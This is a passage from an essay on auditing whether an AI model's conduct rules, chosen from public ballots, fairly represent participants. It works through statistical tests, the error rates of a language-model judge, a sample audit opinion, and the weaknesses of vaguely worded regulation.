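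The company passes by a margin of 12 people, so it could have turned a fail into this pass by altering 12 ballots. If it altered them before sending the hash, the auditor could not detect the change from the hash, but could detect it by confirming ballots with a random sample of participants. A sample of 220 of the 1,000 people would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 12.

### Part two: the answers

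Part two uses the participation test described earlier. In each trial, the auditor removes one person's ballot and comment, repeats the selection of rules, and asks the assistant the same question again.

The sampling plan uses only questions for which the assistant drew on that person's comment. The assistant receives ten of the 1,000 comments at a time, so a random question would involve that person's comment about 1% of the time. In 3,000 trials with random questions, removing the comment would change the assistant's instructions in only about 30.

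The auditor runs three trials for each person, 3,000 in all, and records 12 violations. That is a rate of 0.4%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 0.7%, so the assistant appears to meet the limit of 1%.

| Violations in 3,000 trials | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | Entirely below 1% | Pass |
| 20 to 41 | Includes 1% | No conclusion without more trials |
| 42 or more | Entirely above 1% | Fail |

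These boundaries assume independent trials, but each person takes part in three. If the 12 violations came from 12 different people, there would be little sign of dependence. If four people accounted for all 12, it would be safer to treat each person as one trial. The interval would then run from about 0.1% to just over 1%, and the auditor could not give a pass.

### Who decides which answer a person prefers?

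The draft does not specify this. Suppose the auditor uses a language model as the judge, and it gives the wrong verdict in 1% of cases, whether or not there is a violation. The judge would then report about 30 violations for an assistant that had none. The auditor has only 12 reported violations, and a count that low would occur in about one in 6,000 such audits. The correction described earlier gives a violation rate of −0.6%, which is impossible.

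The judge may instead make mostly one kind of error. If it made up to 30 mistakes in 3,000 verdicts, it could have wrongly reported all 12 violations, or correctly reported all 12 and missed 30 more. The true number of violations could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 42, or 0% to 1.4%. The 1% limit is within that range, so the auditor cannot tell whether the assistant passes.

An error rate of 1% is also optimistic. OpenAI built a model to rank answers according to its Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings only about 80% of the time. That model applied the Model Spec rather than predicting what each person wanted, but its results give no reason to expect 99% accuracy.

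The best repair is to ask the people themselves. Three pairs of answers each is a modest request, since OpenAI's participants ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts. The auditor adds this to the measure:

Each person judges their own pairs without knowing which answer was produced with their input. They see each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and may answer "no clear difference". A pair counts as a violation only if they clearly prefer, both times, the answer produced without their input.

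Suppose the 12 violations come from this repaired test. Some may still be due to chance differences between answers, but those only count against the company. Missed violations could let the company pass when it shouldn't, so the auditor also checks how often people miss them by giving 300 people a pair of answers in which one plainly goes against their ballot. If 270 notice, people catch about 90% of violations. Correcting for the missed 10% raises the estimated rate from 0.4% to about 0.44% and the top of the interval to about 0.8%, which is still below the limit.

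The draft also lacks the responsiveness test described earlier, which would catch an assistant that ignored every comment. The auditor adds 200 trials, reversing one person's comment in each. Independent readers compare the answers from before and after the change and pick the one that better fits the reversed comment. They must pick correctly in at least 120 trials to meet the requirement, which would happen less than 1% of the time by guessing. In this example, they get 148 right, which shows that the comments affect the answers.

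### The opinion

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* recommends that a public audit report show whether the system met each criterion, the overall result and the auditor's formal opinion. The company may check the report before publication, but only for factual errors and important omissions. The opinion in this case could read:

> In our opinion, the company's claim meets the requirement. The largest group of people who wanted the same omitted rule and got none of the rules they had marked had 38 members, below the 50 that would violate the requirement. We tested version 3.1 of the assistant in 3,000 trials. In 12 of them (0.4%), a person clearly preferred the answer the assistant gave without their input. The 95% interval is 0.2% to 0.7%, and its upper end rises to about 0.8% after allowing for violations that people missed, which is still below the 1% limit. This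 opinion does not cover people the company did not consult, later versions of the assistant or its rules, or questions unlike those we sampled. We did not test whether the assistant obeys each of the 20 rules.

The limit on versions matters because these documents change. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the Model Spec around five values, so an audit opinion on the previous text would not cover the new one.

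The last sentence of the opinion is necessary because a company can choose representative rules and still fail to make its model follow them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well their model followed its rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's public models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

An auditor could test separately whether a model follows the rules if they were precise enough. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists 75 principles from the exercise with US adults. Under one, a model should prefer responses that ask for clarification when the question is unclear, which an auditor could test with ambiguous questions. Under another, it should prefer the response that is "most worthwhile", and two auditors could easily disagree about whether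 it had done so.

### A badly written version

A regulator could have started from the same norm and written this instead:

> The assistant's conduct rules shall fairly reflect the diverse views of relevant stakeholders. Appropriate testing shall show that stakeholder input does not lead to significantly worse outcomes.

The company could decide that only its paying customers are "relevant stakeholders". It could use a language model for the "appropriate testing" and call any violation rate insignificant.

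Adding a number alone would not fix this. Suppose the regulator required at least 80% of participants to approve of the rules overall. That requirement is exact and easy to check, but the other 200 people might all want the same omitted rule. The company could pass without giving them any rules, even though a group that size deserves four of the 20.

Suppose that 150 people instead of 38 had marked the rule about personal information but none of the 20 chosen rules. The measure in the detailed requirement would then be 150 × 20/1,000 = 3, and the claim would fail. An auditor applying the vague requirement could still give a favourable opinion by pointing out that most participants liked most of the rules. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* warns that companies may look for lenient auditors, a practice known in finance as opinion shopping. With the vague requirement,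 the company could choose such an auditor without anyone breaking the audit rules.
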